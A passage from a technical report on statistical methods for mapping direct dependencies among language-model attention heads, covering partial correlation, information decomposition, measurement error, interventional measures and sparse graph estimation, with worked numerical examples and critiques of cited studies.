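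The method seems riskier for comparisons between groups. In *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013) found that it changed the rank order of correlations and reversed the direction of differences between autistic people and controls. The same could happen when comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning.

Both sides had a reasonable concern, because the global signal reflects the voxels' own activity as well as common causes such as breathing. Regressing it out removes the false dependence due to common causes but adds another by conditioning on the voxels' activity. A late residual-stream state likewise reflects both common input and the heads' output, and so does its norm, which section 7 discusses as a control for networks of heads. But interpretability researchers, unlike neuroscientists, can record the stream before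 the heads write to it, and so remove common input without conditioning on the heads' output.

### Requiring both correlations

Many brain studies calculate the partial correlation between each pair of regions given all the others. *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation* shows that the structure of a linear network guarantees a partial correlation of zero when neither region acts on the other and they don't both act on a third. A nonzero value can therefore mean a direct link or a common effect.

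Sanchez-Romero and Cole, in *Combining multiple functional connectivity methods to improve causal inferences*, propose keeping a link only if both the plain and the partial correlation support it. This rule excludes links due to a common cause, which produces only a plain correlation, and links due to a pure collider, which produces only a partial one. In simulated neural networks, partial correlation alone improved on plain correlation but gave false links at colliders, and the combined method did better than either. *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex* applied the method to brain scans, computing the partial correlations first to find candidate links.

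The rule works for simple structures but fails for some mixtures of them. In these examples, the noise always has unit variance:

| Structure | Plain | Partial | Rule's verdict | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C drives A and B | 0.50 | 0 | No link | Yes |
| A and B drive C | 0 | −0.50 | No link | Yes |
| U drives A and B, which both drive C | 0.50 | −0.50 | Link | No |
| A drives B directly, and C carries an opposite effect that cancels it | 0 | 0.58 | No link | No |
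| A drives B, and both drive C | 0.71 | 0 | No link | No |
| B is the product A·C from section 4 | 0 | 0 | No link | No |

In the third row, the common cause U produces the plain correlation and conditioning on the common effect C produces the partial one, so the rule reports a link that does not exist. An analyst might notice the problem because the correlations have opposite signs, but if C responds to A − B instead of A + B, both are +0.50.

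The case in the fourth row is a real risk in language models because some heads counteract others, as the negative name movers do. Even partial cancellation between a direct effect and an opposing indirect effect can make the plain correlation too small to detect.

Knowing the layer order corrects the third and fifth rows, because the analyst can leave C out of the controls if it comes after both A and B. The combined rule is most useful when the order is unknown, as it usually is in brain scans. It still helps in a transformer against the hidden colliders described above, because M-bias and a hub shared with U both leave the plain correlation at zero.

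*Discordant attributes* notes that regularisation partly solves the problem. If a ridge penalty halves the coefficients in the collider example, the partial correlation shrinks from −0.50 to −0.33. But the same penalty leaves part of a genuine hub in the residuals, as section 3 showed.

### Interaction information

The change in dependence after conditioning has its own name, interaction information, which Runge also used in section 3:

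Interaction information = I(A;B) − I(A;B|C)

With this sign convention, a positive value means conditioning on C reduces the dependence, and a negative value means conditioning increases it. Some authors subtract in the other order, so a reader has to check the definition before comparing signs. In the worked example of section 3, the interaction information is 0.337 − 0.056 = +0.281 nats. In the collider example, it is 0 − 0.144 = −0.144 nats.

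Mutual information minus conditional mutual information is the same whichever of the three variables the analyst conditions on. In the collider example, A and C share 0.203 nats, which rises to 0.347 after conditioning on B, so the difference is again −0.144. A negative value therefore cannot identify which variable is the collider.

The mutual information between A and B can equal their conditional mutual information given C even when the three variables are related. This happens when conditioning on C removes some of the dependence between A and B and creates an equal amount.

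### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition separates these opposing contributions. Take B as the target, and divide what A and C together reveal about it into four parts:

- redundant information, which either A or C provides on its own
- information unique to A
- information unique to C
- synergistic information, which only A and C together provide

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, set out how these parts add up to the ordinary measures. For A and B, the relevant sums are:

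I(A;B) = redundant + unique to A

I(A;B|C) = unique to A + synergistic

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that interaction information is the redundant part minus the synergistic part. Conditioning on the hub removes the information about B that A and C each provide, but adds the information about B that is available only from A and C together.

CMI is therefore only an upper bound on unique information, although analysts sometimes read it as a direct measure. Mechanistic Validity's *C02 — Conditional Mutual Information*, a guide for interpretability researchers, describes the CMI between a head and the output, given the other heads, as the head's unique information. Elsewhere the guide correctly says that CMI is an upper bound and that a rise after conditioning indicates synergy. If the output were the product of independent ±1 signals from two heads, each head would have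 a CMI of one bit and no unique information.

Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the four parts. The ordinary measures give three equations for four unknowns, so an analyst has to add a definition, usually of redundancy. A common one sets redundancy to the smaller of I(A;B) and I(C;B). In section 3's example, both are 0.337 nats, so all the information A has about B is redundant and none is unique. The remaining 0.056 nats, which an analyst might have taken for a direct link, is then entirely synergistic. Riedl and Rosas say that this definition suits Gaussian variables but may only give an upper bound on redundancy in other cases. Less redundancy would mean more unique information and less synergy.

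A rise in dependence after conditioning means that synergy exceeds redundancy, but we can't identify the mechanism from the rise alone. *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation* mentions the total number of objects in an image as a label that can have this effect. The total is a collider, so once we know it, we can work out the number of objects in one half of the image from the number in the other. In other cases, the network may be combining A and C to compute B.

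These two mechanisms can produce identical data. In the product example, A and C are independent and the network computes B = A·C. Suppose instead that A and B are independent and C = A·B, which makes C a collider. Both versions give the same four combinations of values, each with probability 1/4, so no statistical measure can distinguish them. Layer order does distinguish them, because C comes before B in the first version and after it in the second. Even if C comes before B, a hidden cause could still be responsible for the synergy, and only an intervention can exclude that.

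### Synergy and redundancy among attention heads

Two recent studies measured synergy and redundancy in language models. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had several models write 100-token responses to prompts from six task categories, and recorded the norm of each head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they used a version of the decomposition that applies to the information the pair's present values give about its future values. They ranked every head by its average synergy and by its average redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other.

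Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and among the expert modules of a DeepSeek model, which sends each token through a few of these small networks. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

The researchers also switched off heads in order of synergy, which changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. When they fine-tuned half of the heads in a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, choosing the more synergistic half gave the largest improvement. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

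These experiments show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but not that synergy is the reason. The random heads came from the whole model, so the results may partly reflect the importance of the middle layers. A comparison with less synergistic heads in the same layers would help separate these explanations. The measurements are also approximate. They use the norm of each head's output, which omits its direction, cover only pairs of heads, and use the smaller-of-two definition of redundancy. The score is a difference of ranks, so it shows which heads are more synergistic than others, but not whether synergy exceeds redundancy in any head. It also does not show whether a third head accounts for the dependence between a pair, because the target is the pair's own future.

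*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) studied groups of three heads in the first layer of GPT-2 and of BERT. Each head's signal was the list of tokens it attended to most while the model read each of 500 mathematics problems. The three-head term was negative for every group. The paper uses the opposite sign convention to this report, so these values indicate redundancy and would be positive here.

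The result probably comes from the small sample. In BERT, almost every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215 nats, which is ln 500, the largest entropy that can be estimated from 500 examples. The calculation gives this value if each head's 500 lists are all different. When every entropy is at this maximum, a three-head term is −6.215, whether or not the heads are related.

The one three-head value reported for GPT-2 fits the same explanation. Head 1 has a lower entropy than the others, and its lowest mutual information with another head is about 5.4 nats. If the other entropies are at the ceiling, any group containing head 1 has a term equal to the negative of head 1's entropy. The reported value for heads 0, 1 and 2 is −5.403. Shuffling the problems separately for each head would test this explanation, because it removes any real dependence between heads but keeps the effect of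 the small sample.

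## Hubs that are measured badly or duplicate another component

Regressing out a hub can give misleading results even when the hub is in the right place in the causal structure. If the analyst measures the hub inaccurately, the regression leaves some of its influence behind, and a dependence that the hub fully explains seems to remain. If the hub nearly duplicates A, the regression removes almost all of A's variation, and the hub can look like a perfect mediator even if it has no effect on B.

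### Noise in the hub signal

Suppose A and B correlate at 0.5 only because C drives both. Instead of C, the analyst records M, which is C plus independent noise. The reliability of M is the share of its variance that comes from C:

r = var(C) / var(M)

The noise leaves the covariance between A and the hub signal unchanged but makes the hub signal more variable, so the correlations shrink to ρAM = √r·ρAC and ρBM = √r·ρBC. Since C accounts for the whole dependence, ρAB = ρAC·ρBC. Section 3's formula then gives

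ρ(AB·M) = (1 − r)·ρAB / √((1 − r·ρAC²)(1 − r·ρBC²))

If A and B have a correlation of 0.5 that is entirely due to C, and both are equally correlated with C, then each squared correlation with C is 0.5. If C is measured with a reliability of 0.8, the partial correlation between A and B given the measured C is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17, when it should be 0. With 10,000 independent observations, that is about 17 standard errors from zero.

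| Reliability of the hub signal | Partial correlation (should be 0) | Observations at which it reaches 5% significance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 39,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1,700 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 470 |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 140 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 36 |

Psychologists have the same problem when they control for a trait measured by a questionnaire. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowered the correlation between sales and deaths from 0.49 to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, lowered it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings still left a false link 92% of the time.

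Larger samples made the problem worse. With true correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, the false-positive rate at 30,000 observations was 25% instead of 5%. The rate usually peaked at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, because Westfall and Yarkoni made the predictor as unreliable as the control, and two very noisy signals correlate only weakly with anything. If only the hub is noisy, the false partial correlation keeps growing as reliability falls, until it equals the raw correlation. Independent noise in A or B cannot create a false link, though it can hide a real one.

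### Where the error comes from in a neural network

Software records activations almost exactly, so measurement error here is the gap between the number the analyst regresses out and the information the hub passes on. A norm can have reliability close to zero because it can stay nearly constant while that information changes (section 2).

The reliability of principal components is harder to judge. Components that hold 90% of the hub's variance may keep all, some or none of the signal that A and B share, so their reliability is not necessarily 0.9.

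A sparse-autoencoder feature may miss some of the tokens it should respond to. Suppose a property is present on 5% of tokens, and the feature activates on 80% of those tokens and on no others. The squared correlation between feature and property, which serves as r in the formula, is then 0.79. Even though the feature is fairly accurate, regressing it out would again lower a correlation of 0.5 only to 0.17.

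Averaging several imperfect signals of the same property helps if their errors are independent. Westfall and Yarkoni note that six questionnaire items, each with a reliability of 0.4, make a scale with a reliability of 0.8. By the table above, a reliability of 0.8 is still too low to support a claim about a direct link in a large sample.

When only one signal is available, they recommend assuming a reliability, correcting for it, and repeating the analysis over a range of assumed values. For three variables, the corrected partial correlation is

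(ρAB − ρAM·ρBM/r) / √((1 − ρAM²/r)(1 − ρBM²/r))

This is zero when r equals the break-even reliability, ρAM·ρBM/ρAB, which is 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.8 in section 3's example. The partial correlation of 0.327 in that example was 4.7 standard errors from zero, but it would disappear if the S-inhibition signal had a reliability of 0.8. Anyone who calls it a direct link has to argue that the signal is more reliable than that.

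The correction assumes the error is unrelated to A and B. But the directions an analyst discards from a hub may well be related to both, and then the corrected value can be too high or too low.

Measurement error can also make one signal look like two. Westfall and Yarkoni considered an outcome that correlates at 0.5 with a trait, and two questionnaires that each measure the trait with a reliability of 0.8. With 300 people, more than 65% of regressions of the outcome on both questionnaires show a separate contribution from each. Similarly, if A and C are noisy versions of one upstream feature that drives B, a regression of B on both will give each a nonzero coefficient.

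### An idle copy that looks like a mediator

Now suppose A acts directly on B, with B equal to A plus noise of variance 1. The hub C equals A plus noise of variance 0.01, and no other component reads it. If A has variance 1, A and B correlate at 0.71.

Regressing out C leaves only 0.01/1.01 of A's variance, or about 1%. The residual of B is this small remainder plus the noise of variance 1, so

ρ(AB·C) = √(0.0099 / 1.0099) = 0.10

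The information that A and B share falls by 99%, from 0.347 to 0.005 nats. With 200 prompts, the remaining correlation is 1.4 standard errors from zero, so an analyst would probably conclude that C screens off A from B. If C lies between A and B in the network, it will look like a mediator, even though altering it would change nothing.

The joint regression from section 3 is less misleading, because the true coefficients in a regression of B on A and C are 1 for A and 0 for C, as they should be. But so little of A's variance is left that 200 prompts give a standard error of 0.7 for A's coefficient, about what 2 prompts would give if the hub were unrelated to A. It would take about 20,000 prompts to match the precision that 200 would give with an unrelated hub.

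Even the coefficients are wrong if the analyst records A less accurately than its copy, C. If the recording of A has noise of variance 0.1, the coefficients become 0.09 for A and 0.90 for C. C then seems to have ten times the influence of A, although only A has any effect.

Language models plausibly contain near-copies. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* found that a few heads can often predict another, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports interactions suggesting that some backup heads duplicate the name movers. Copies can also arise through the residual stream, because any later component that reads the direction a head wrote to can reproduce that head's signal.

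### Why CMI does not measure causal strength

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, give a version without noise. A coin toss determines both A and C, and B copies A. Anyone who knows C also knows A, so I(A;B|C) is zero, even though A completely controls B.

They propose replacing observation with intervention. Write do(c) for setting C to the value c regardless of what would normally determine it. Their measure, information flow, has the same form as CMI but uses the probabilities that result from setting A and C:

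I(A→B|do(C)) = Σ p(c) p(a|do(c)) p(b|do(a,c)) log [ p(b|do(a,c)) / Σₐ′ p(a′|do(c)) p(b|do(a′,c)) ]

In the example, setting C leaves A free to vary, and B still copies A, so the information flow is 1 bit.

A small change to the example shows that no statistic computed from recorded activations could replace this. Suppose B copies A when A and C agree, but is set by a coin toss when they differ. A and C never differ in the recorded data, so the data look exactly the same as before. But the information flow is only 0.31 bits, because C now partly determines whether A can control B.

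Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, agree that CMI fails but also object to information flow. Suppose A copies C, and B is 0 when A and C are equal and 1 when they differ, so B is always 0. Setting C also fixes A, so the information flow from A to B is zero, even though B stays at 0 only because it receives both A and C. Information flow also depends on whether C drives A or A drives C, which they consider irrelevant to the strength of the link from A to B.

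They measure a link by cutting it. B keeps its real input from C but receives, in place of A, a value drawn independently from A's usual distribution. The strength of the link is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the original distribution and the one after the cut:

S(A→B) = Σ p(a,b,c) log [ p(b|a,c) / Σₐ′ p(b|a′,c) p(a′) ]

Applied to the two coin-toss mechanisms, the three measures give these values in bits:

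| How B works | CMI given C | Information flow | Strength of the cut link |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always copies A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B copies A if A and C agree, and otherwise tosses a coin | 0 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

The last two columns differ in the second row because information flow averages over all combinations of A and C, including those that never occur naturally, while the strength of the cut link averages only over those that do.

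Janzing and colleagues prove that CMI can only underestimate the strength of a direct link when A and C are the only causes of B:

S(A→B) = I(A;B|C) + D

D is the divergence between B's distribution given C before and after the cut. It is never negative. If A and C are independent, D is zero and CMI measures strength correctly. If C is an exact copy of A, CMI is zero and D equals the full strength. In the linear example with the idle hub, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.347 nats and a CMI of 0.005, while the link from C to B has a strength of zero.

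Using the formula requires knowing how B responds to pairs of A and C values that may never occur together, so recorded data alone may not be enough. In a neural network, a researcher can create these pairs by running the model on one prompt while giving B the activation of A from another. Section 8 covers such experiments.

Cutting links one at a time can still miss the influence of components that duplicate each other, so these have to be tested together. Janzing and colleagues describe a component that takes a majority vote among several copies of one bit. With three copies, each link on its own has a strength of zero, because the other two copies still form a majority when it is cut. The three links together have a strength of 1 bit.

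*Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) studies another interventional measure, which is how much setting A reduces uncertainty about B on average. It can be negative. In the example where B is always 0, setting A at random makes B as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the measure is −1 bit.

Runge nevertheless builds measures of information transfer on CMI, for two reasons. The work concerns systems such as the climate, on which nobody can run the necessary experiments. Runge also wants a measure of coupling that, unlike plain mutual information, does not depend on how outside processes drive the two variables. The first reason does not apply to a neural network that researchers can alter at will. Runge's measures also trace the random noise that enters each process, and a trained transformer normally has no such noise.

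### Components that are exact functions of their inputs

As section 5 noted, the residual stream entering a layer, taken at all token positions, determines every head in that layer. The CMI between any two of those heads given that stream is therefore zero, however they are related.

Residuals from a linear regression can still correlate, even perfectly. Suppose the layer's input is a single standard normal number C, with A = max(0, C) and B = max(0, −C). The raw correlation between A and B is −0.47. The best linear predictions from C are C/2 plus a constant for A and −C/2 plus the same constant for B, so both residuals equal |C|/2 minus its mean. The partial correlation is therefore +1, and it comes entirely from the curvature that the linear regression could not remove.

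Conditioning only on the stream at the current token is less extreme, because attention heads also read earlier tokens and their outputs can still vary. The remaining dependence between the two heads includes the effect of anything they both read from those tokens.

The opposite problem arises when B is an exact function of A and C. If B = A + C, with A and C independent and continuous, then once C is known, A determines B exactly, so the CMI is infinite. Adding noise to B makes the CMI finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. The table compares this case with one in which other components also contribute independent variation to B, with variance 0.5.

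| Variance of the added noise | CMI if B = A + C exactly (nats) | CMI if other components also affect B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 2.31 | 0.54 |
| 0.001 | 3.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.55 |

The first CMI column rises without limit as the noise shrinks, while the second settles at 0.55. The coefficient of A in a regression of B on A and C stays at 1 in both cases, so it is more useful to report when B is close to an exact function.

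Researchers ran into this problem when studying how networks learn. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that the mutual information between a layer and the input first rises during training and then falls. They suggested that this compression explains why networks perform well on new data. Their small network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, and they estimated the information by sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins.

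Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, 2019) reproduced the fall in estimated mutual information with the original activation function, tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grew, more outputs landed in the two outermost bins, which lowered the estimate. The fall disappeared when they used an activation function with no upper limit.

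Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that the true mutual information in the tanh network stays at ln 4,096, or 8.3 nats, throughout training, because each of the 4,096 inputs almost always produces a different activation. The estimates approached this value as the bins became narrower. With wider bins, they measured how tightly the activations clustered, which is a real property of the network but not its mutual information with the input. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen later confirmed that different ways of binning could support or contradict the original claims.

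With many neurons, even coarse bins don't help. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron, and the estimate was still about ln 10,000 in every layer, because nearly every one of the 10,000 images fell into a different combination of bins. The values near ln 500 for BERT's heads, discussed in section 5, probably have the same cause.

One remedy is to make noise part of the network. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron during training and use. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the digit network made about 51 errors, compared with 50 without noise. At 0.5, it made about 2,200. *Shannon observables* (2025) describes another remedy, restricting activations to a small set of values during training and testing.

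Neither remedy suits an analyst studying a finished language model. The analyst could add noise to the recorded activations, but Saxe and colleagues object that such noise is arbitrary because the network does not contain it. Two networks that compute the same function can then have different mutual information values. Estimation also requires many samples. Even for the small network, whose widest layer had 12 neurons, Goldfeld and colleagues needed 4 billion samples to guarantee an error within about 0.8 nats, though their estimates stopped changing at 4 million.

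### Checks on the hub

The analyst should report the break-even reliability next to any remaining partial correlation. To estimate the reliability of a sparse-autoencoder feature, one can train two autoencoders separately and correlate their versions of the feature. This correlation equals the reliability if the two versions have independent and equally large errors, but it is too high if both miss the same tokens. If the hub was recorded as a norm or a few principal components, the analyst can repeat the test with more of its directions, using held-out residuals. A partial correlation that keeps shrinking as directions are added suggests that the smaller recording left out part of the hub.

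The share of A's variance left after regression, multiplied by the number of independent observations, roughly indicates how much evidence remains. If the result is only 2, as in the idle-copy example, the data cannot support a claim that A has no direct link to B.

Swapping the roles of A and C also helps. In the idle-copy example, the partial correlation between C and B given A is 0, and the one between A and B given C is 0.10. If C were a real mediator with the same small noise, and B received its signal only through C, the two values would be reversed. With 200 prompts, a partial correlation of 0.10 would not be distinguishable from 0, so the data could not separate A from its copy.

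**Added noise.** Before reporting a CMI between continuous signals, the analyst should re-estimate it with several sizes of noise added to the recorded activations. If the value levels off as the noise shrinks, as in the last column of the table above, it reflects the dependence rather than the choice of noise. If it keeps rising by about the same amount each time the noise variance falls tenfold, B is probably close to an exact function of A and C. The sample has to be large enough to show that rise, since any estimator reaches a ceiling in a small sample.

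Adding random noise to the hub's output while the network runs has a different purpose, which is to test whether the hub influences B. If B carries no trace of the noise, the hub does not influence B on the prompts tested. Ay and Polani compare this method to putting dye in a river to see where the water goes. They warn that, unlike water, information does not simply add up, so the amount of noise that reaches B does not measure how much information the hub normally sends there.

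## Mapping direct dependencies among many components

The tests so far each involve three components. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and each pair has 142 other heads that could be its hub. An analyst can condition each pair on all the other components at once, rather than one at a time, and draw a link wherever dependence remains. A link in the resulting graph is "direct" only in the sense that the other recorded components do not account for it.

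### The precision matrix

The starting point is the covariance matrix of all the components, Σ. Its inverse, Θ = Σ⁻¹, is the precision matrix. For the three heads in section 3's example, whose correlations were 0.7 (A and B), 0.8 (A and C) and 0.7 (B and C), it is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.11 | −0.85 | −1.89 |
| B | −0.85 | 2.20 | −0.85 |
| C | −1.89 | −0.85 | 3.11 |

If θᵢⱼ is the entry for components i and j, their partial correlation given all the others is

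ρ(ij·rest) = −θᵢⱼ / √(θᵢᵢ θⱼⱼ)

For A and B this gives 0.327, as before. The same matrix gives 0.61 for A and C given B, and 0.33 for B and C given A, so one inversion replaces a separate pair of regressions for every link. The reciprocal of each diagonal entry, 1/θᵢᵢ, is the variance of component i that the others cannot predict, which is 0.32 for A.

For Gaussian data, a zero in this matrix means conditional independence. The joint density of centred Gaussian variables is proportional to

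exp(−½ Σᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ)

and xᵢ and xⱼ appear together only in the terms with θᵢⱼ. If θᵢⱼ is zero, the density splits into one factor without xⱼ and another without xᵢ, so the two are independent once the rest are known. For other distributions, a zero means only that the partial correlation is zero, with the exceptions described in section 4.

Inverting the matrix takes a lot of data. With fewer independent observations than components, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse. The estimate in Section 2 was that 100,000 tokens could be equivalent to as few as 97 independent observations for a signal that changes only between passages, which is too few for 144 heads. Even when the inverse exists, each conditioning variable removes a degree of freedom. With 200 prompts, the standard error of a partial correlation is 0.071 when conditioning on one hub and 0.135 when conditioning on the other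 142 heads.

### Sparse estimates

The usual remedy is to assume that most pairs have no direct link. The graphical lasso finds the precision matrix that minimises

−ln det Θ + tr(SΘ) + ρ Σ |θᵢⱼ|

where S is the sample covariance matrix. As *Anomaly Detection via Graphical Lasso* (2018) explains, the first two terms measure how badly Θ fits Gaussian data, and the last is a penalty that favours zeros. An entry stays at exactly zero unless moving it improves the fit by more than the penalty costs. A larger ρ gives a sparser graph.

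The nodewise lasso regresses each component on all the others, with a penalty λ on the sum of the absolute coefficients, and links the component to those whose coefficients are not zero. This works because the coefficient of j in the unpenalised regression for i is −θᵢⱼ/θᵢᵢ, which is zero exactly when θᵢⱼ is. Each pair appears in two regressions, and a cautious analyst keeps the link only if both regressions include it. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* introduced this method and proved that, under certain conditions, it recovers a sparse graph as the sample grows.

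The two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Suppose A and B have correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with C, which accounts for all the dependence between them. Their correlation is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the true θ(AB) is zero. With a penalty of ρ = 0.1 on the off-diagonal entries, the graphical lasso shrinks the correlations with C to 0.7 and 0.6. These account for a correlation of only 0.42 between A and B, so the method adds a direct link to cover part of the remaining 0.14, with a partial correlation of 0.07. In a triple like this one, the false link appears whenever the unshrunk correlations with C add up to more than 1 + ρ.

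The nodewise lasso avoids the error here. Shrinking C's coefficient by 0.1 leaves a covariance of 0.07 between B and the unexplained part of A, and 0.08 between A and the unexplained part of B. Neither exceeds the penalty. But if A and B both correlate at 0.6 with each of two independent hubs, the remaining covariance is 0.12, which exceeds the penalty and produces a false link in both regressions.

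Shrinking the hub's coefficients removes only part of its effect, as with ridge regression in section 3. It is therefore safer to use the lasso only to choose candidate links, then use separate documents to re-estimate their partial correlations without a penalty.

### One hub or everything else

Conditioning on more components controls for more common causes, but some of those components may be colliders. Suppose U₁ and U₂ are independent noise variables with variance 1. Both drive A and B, which both feed a later component C. A, B and C each also have their own independent noise of variance 1, and neither A nor B acts on the other.

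| Held fixed | Correlation between A and B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 |
| U₁ | 0.50 |
| U₁ and U₂ (everything before A and B) | 0 |
| U₁, U₂ and C (everything else) | −0.50 |

An analyst who tests U₁ as a hub will correctly find that it explains part of the dependence, but the full precision matrix shows a strong direct link that does not exist.

Redundancy causes another difference. Section 2 described a network in which every pair of heads correlates at r and the partial correlation given any k others is r/(1 + kr). With r = 0.75, conditioning on one hub lowers the correlation to 0.43, and conditioning on all 142 other heads lowers it to 0.007. That is too small to detect with 11,000 effective observations, so a sparse method would probably return an empty graph for 144 strongly correlated heads. Leaving one head out of the conditioning set barely changes the 0.007, so no single head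 in this network would look like a hub. An empty graph can therefore mean that the components share little information, or that they are so redundant that no pair shares anything the other components lack.

An analyst can also combine the two approaches by regressing out an outside variable and then conditioning the residuals on one another. *A Projection Based Conditional Dependence Measure* (2015) treats these as separate steps for answering different questions. In its simulations with 300 observations, flexible regressions recovered the dependency graph much better than linear ones when the observed variables depended on the square of the outside variable.

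### Conditioning only on earlier components

A transformer's layer order can be used to avoid the collider in the table. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a lasso that predicts each component only from components the network computes before it, with all backward coefficients fixed at zero. Nothing downstream of a pair therefore enters the regression. The hidden collider from section 5 (A→C←U→B) is still possible if U is not among the recorded components.

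The method, CircuitLasso, is one of the few in this area with an answer key. Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose circuits are known because their makers trained them to contain those circuits. They averaged each activation over the tokens of a prompt, and compared the results with two methods that estimate each link's effect on the output from gradients: edge attribution patching (EAP) and a refined version, EAP-ig. These are the average errors per circuit in the 16 synthetic cases:

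| Method | False links | Missed links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.1 |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.2 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.3 |
| Reporting no links at all | 0 | 3.31 | 3.3 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that their method, CircuitLasso, is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast (16 seconds per case against 49, with the indirect-object task included). CircuitLasso finds 43% of the true links and makes only one fewer error per circuit than an empty graph would (last row, derived from the number of true links in each circuit). On this benchmark, regression on recorded activations roughly matches methods that use gradients, but none of these methods recovers most of the circuit.

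A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors but took 3.7 times as long. Yin and colleagues describe the linear model as a stand-in for the network's real computation and warn against reading its coefficients as causal effects. For example, they applied the method to sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences written to test grammar. It linked a feature for hunger and thirst in one layer to a feature for words ending in "-self" in the next, which they attribute to the two ideas often occurring in the same sentences.

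### Attention heads with one common signal removed

Li and colleagues regressed out the residual-stream norm in one version of their map, but they never conditioned on other heads. That version is the single-hub test of section 3, with the norm as the hub for every pair.

Whether that variable is safe to remove depends on the layer it comes from. Li and colleagues write it as the norm of R⁽⁰⁾ but do not define the superscript. By the usual convention, R⁽⁰⁾ is the stream before layer 0, so its norm cannot be a collider because no head has written to the stream yet. A norm taken after the heads had written would be a collider, for the reasons given in section 5.

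If the usual convention applies, regressing out the initial norm removes very little. In GPT-2 Small, the initial stream is the sum of the token and position embeddings, so its norm depends only on the token and its position. In Llama-3.1-8B, which handles position inside the attention heads, the norm depends only on the token. Li and colleagues say they use the regression because heads in the same layer share what all the earlier layers have written to the stream, but the initial norm is computed before any of those layers write to it.

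The results are consistent with this reading. Section 2 gave the share of indirect-object heads in GPT-2 Small that fell into the same community (a group of strongly connected heads) as most heads with their role. Li and colleagues also scored the match between community and role by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

| Map | NMI with circuit roles | Heads in their role's main community |
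|---|---|---|
| Norm not removed | 0.41 | 85% |
| Norm removed | 0.37 | 81% |
| Roles shuffled among the heads | 0.17 | 66% |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 70% |

Removing the norm lowered the match from 85% to 81%, a difference of one head out of 26, so it did not improve the match or clearly worsen it. The comparison with shuffled roles is the most informative, because 26 heads with seven roles will match any set of communities to some extent by chance. The trained network's advantage is smaller when measured against 0.17 instead of 0.05, but it is still significant, with p-values of 0.0003 without the regression and 0.002 with it.

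Li and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B against a known feature of its architecture. The model has 1,024 heads in groups of four, and the heads in each group share keys and values. After removing the norm, they found an average correlation strength of 0.360 between heads in the same group and 0.176 between heads in different groups of the same layer. Heads in the same group also tended to belong to the same community. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads fell into its main community, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled heads within layers. None of the 10,000 shuffles matched either result.

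This is good evidence that the map reflects real structure. It also proves that the links are not direct, since heads in the same layer cannot act on one another. The entire 0.360 comes from common causes, such as the keys and values the group shares, and removing the norm did not eliminate it.

Li and colleagues also set negative correlations to zero before looking for communities, partly to avoid the false negative correlations that global-signal regression creates in brain scans. But the discarded correlations may have been real, because a norm measured before any head has written its output is not an average of the heads' signals.

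### Testing thousands of pairs

Building a dependency graph requires one test per pair of components, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If no two components were related, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 515 false links among GPT-2 Small's attention heads and 26,000 among Llama-3.1-8B's. A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features has 8.6 billion pairs, so it would produce about 430 million false links.

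Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) limits the chance of even one false link. For 10,296 pairs, the threshold becomes 0.0000049, or about 4.6 standard errors. With 11,000 effective observations and the other 142 heads held fixed, a partial correlation must exceed 0.044 to count as a link.

For a map, it is usually enough to control the false discovery rate from section 2. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits it to a chosen level q:

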